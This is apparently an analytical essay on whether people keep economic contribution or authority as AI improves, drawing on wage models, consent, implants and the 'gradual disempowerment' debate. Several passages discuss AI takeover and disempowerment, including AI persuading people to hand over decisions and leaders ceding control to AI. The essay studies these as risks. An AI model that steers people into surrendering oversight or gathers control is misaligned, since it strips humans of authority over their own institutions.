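AI need not make workers poorer. A group of them could always leave and produce things as they did before AI, so total wages are at least as high as they were then if labour and computing are the only scarce resources. The argument is weaker if the group also needs land that AI companies want to buy.

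Restrepo's limit may be some way off. He cites estimates that a human brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second and all the world's computers together about $10^{21}$, so eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing grows about tenfold a year, counting investment and better algorithms. At that rate, the computers would catch up in five to seven years. Operations per second are a crude measure, since a program may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

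The last tasks could also take much longer to automate than the first. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find that even where machines eventually do everything, the share of tasks people do may shrink according to a power law. For example, if that share halves between the tenth year and the twentieth, it might not halve again until the fortieth. In their model, economic growth can explode while wages stagnate.

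An obvious objection to Restrepo is that people want a human touch. He replies that nobody would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it wasn't human. This is convincing where people want only the result, but sometimes they want a person to be involved. No amount of computing can supply a visit from an old friend or a chess championship between people. If everyone kept spending a tenth of their income on such things, labour would keep a tenth of all income, however rich the world became. Restrepo expects spending on live performance and similar work to fall behind the rest of the economy, and it is hard to know whether he is right. But this kind of demand protects jobs without keeping people part of the intelligence, because musicians with a secure income would not make the collective any better at solving problems.

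### What only people know, or can agree to

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could collect all the scattered knowledge people have of their own circumstances. A shopkeeper knows which customers will pay late, and a nurse notices that a patient has stopped joking. If such knowledge affects the answer and machines cannot get it, people will keep improving on the machines' answers, however well the machines reason.

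As in Amin and colleagues' model of overlapping information, the advantage lasts only until the machine gets its own source, such as the shop's payment records. The hardest things to learn without asking people are about the people themselves, such as how much a treatment hurts and whether it is worth it to them. Even there, an AI that has followed a patient for years might predict her answer better than her family could.

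Predicting a person's answer is different from getting it, though. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that a patient will agree to an operation. A surgeon who operates without asking her has wronged her, even if she would have said yes. Consent therefore doesn't become redundant as AI improves, and neither does choosing goals, if people are entitled to choose their own. Making these decisions seems to me the most durable human role, but it depends on people's authority to decide and needs hardly any skill.

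Whether the human role lasts also depends on whether others will wait for people's answer. If a company has to ask residents before it builds and its competitor doesn't, the residents are a bottleneck, like the bridge engineers. The AI that needs consent may also write the explanation people use to decide, so they can agree to almost anything even when they are free to refuse.

### Making people faster

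Another proposal is to improve people with implants, drugs or genetic changes, which might let them keep up with machines. Linking people directly to machines might also join the two so closely that comparing them no longer makes sense. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a brain implant had let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly communicate at 62 words a minute. This restored only part of the ability she had lost, since ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

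A faster connection would speed up only communication. Suppose the bridge engineers spend half of their five days reading the machines' output and explaining what they want. If an implant made this instantaneous, the firm would be 29 times faster than at the start instead of 17, but it could never be more than 40 times faster, because the engineers would think no faster than before.

The implant would have to do some of the engineer's thinking to speed it up. Clark and Chalmers would probably count it as part of the engineer's mind, so one could say that the engineer had kept up. But a rival firm could run the same software without an engineer. The engineer's brain contributes only if the software does worse without it, so the question is still whether people add anything to what AI can do alone. Genetic changes also take a generation to produce a working adult, while developers can replace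 software every few months. Even if enhancement never made people useful engineers again, it might still help them understand what they are asked to authorise.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies have needed them as workers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that institutions have served people partly because of this need. If machines can do the work and the thinking more cheaply, institutions can prosper while neglecting the people they were meant to serve. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*. It can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, because people lose influence when institutions no longer need their contributions.

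The losses can reinforce each other. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, so it may pass laws that suit the companies. AI systems that write most of what people read may persuade them to hand over more decisions. Making each AI follow its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because an AI can faithfully serve a company that no longer needs the public. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that AI which replaces labour gives powerful people less incentive to care about everyone else.

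Oil is a partial precedent. Some governments that rely on oil revenue tax their citizens lightly and ignore them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. Norway still needs Norwegians, though, to run its hospitals and oil industry.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers the most detailed criticism. People who lose their wages can still own companies, land and computers, and AI can invest for them. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. Since few people own much, the likely result is a small and very powerful elite, which is a serious danger but not the disempowerment of everyone. The essay guesses that total human disempowerment by well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned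 AI.

Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A pensioner who loses his pension may starve because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, he may be unable to earn more. Owners can also lose control while formally keeping what they own. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the name of the king, who has no say in how much it collects. Critics answer that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. I think both are right. The king's position shows that formal ownership can survive without control, but his predecessors' fate is poor evidence that control slips away unnoticed.

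It is harder to explain why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose control. With honest AI advisers, they could see the loss of control coming and agree to stop. One answer is that a leader might happily accept a lifetime of wealth and power in return for leaving an AI in charge afterwards. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on rivals to do the same.

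The two sides also disagree about whether handing decisions to AI is bad. If the AI is wiser and means well, people might get more of what they want by letting it decide. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing AI would gain power in a sudden takeover doesn't by itself show that people would lose it. A patient with an excellent AI adviser, for example, may have more control over her treatment than she had before. Much depends on whom the AI serves. If a government's AI is loyal to the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, but if it is loyal to the president personally, the president may become a dictator.

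Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. They describe changes that reinforce one another and lead towards disaster, but hardly any that provoke resistance. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of being replaced could therefore cause political upheaval long before AI could replace anyone, and that upheaval could slow AI's development or change its direction.

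This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as inevitable, but it is strongest while people are still needed. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a government that orders troops to fire on a crowd needs the troops to obey. If machines replaced workers and soldiers, people would have to rely on votes and courts, which need somebody to enforce their decisions. People who want lasting rights over AI would do better to secure them before losing this leverage.

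### Contributors, authorities or neither

If AI becomes much more capable, people may still contribute skill or knowledge, they may contribute little but keep authority, or they may do neither. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi describes the second possibility as an equilibrium that people would need to establish, in which AI is more capable in essentially all domains but people keep effective control. The outcome can also differ between people. If a few owners direct the AI and everyone else lives on what the owners allow them, most people neither contribute nor have authority.

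If AI systems ran a waterworks together with its former chief engineer, we could tell her position from what happened when she was away and when she said no.

| Her position | She is away for a month | She rejects a plan for a new reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | More pipes burst | The AI systems look for what they missed |
| Authority | The water is as good as ever, but major decisions wait | Nobody builds the reservoir |
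| Neither | Nothing changes | Construction begins anyway |

A human contributor is busy and probably well paid because the AI systems need answers that they can't get elsewhere, but she often delays their work while she thinks.

If she keeps only her authority, her days are quieter. She reads summaries of plans she could not have made and decides whether the town would rather have cheaper water or a fuller river. She may find this less satisfying than engineering, and engineering itself can become less satisfying while she still does it. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models how work can lose its meaning once everyone knows that a machine could do it, even before the machine takes over.

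Having neither might feel much the same from day to day. The water is clean, the bills are low, and the waterworks still sends her plans to sign and asks for her opinion. If she always agrees with the plans, she can't tell whether her signature matters.

People stop being contributors when machines take over the last tasks that need them. Restrepo shows that this could be gradual or abrupt. If computing is the scarce resource, machines take over tasks one by one as computing gets cheaper, and wages change smoothly. If machines lack the algorithms, workers with a skill that machines don't have can earn a large premium until somebody finds the algorithm, and then their wages drop at once. An abrupt change would leave people less time to secure any authority that didn't depend on their usefulness.

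Competition can then erode that authority, at a rate that depends on how people exercise it. Suppose human decisions make up only 0.1% of the original work, because people set the goals and rules and leave the details to machines. If machines become 100 times faster than people, the whole process becomes 91 times faster, and a competitor that left people out would be only about 10% faster still. If machines become 10,000 times faster, the process with people becomes 909 times faster, and the competitor would be about 11 times as fast as that. By then, people would probably keep their authority only if every competitor had to follow the same rules.

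People would find it harder to regain authority than to keep it, because once they were no longer needed, they would have little to bargain with. They might start contributing again by accident. If the data centres failed for a month, for example, the town would again need its former chief engineer, who could help if she still remembered how to run the pumps by hand.
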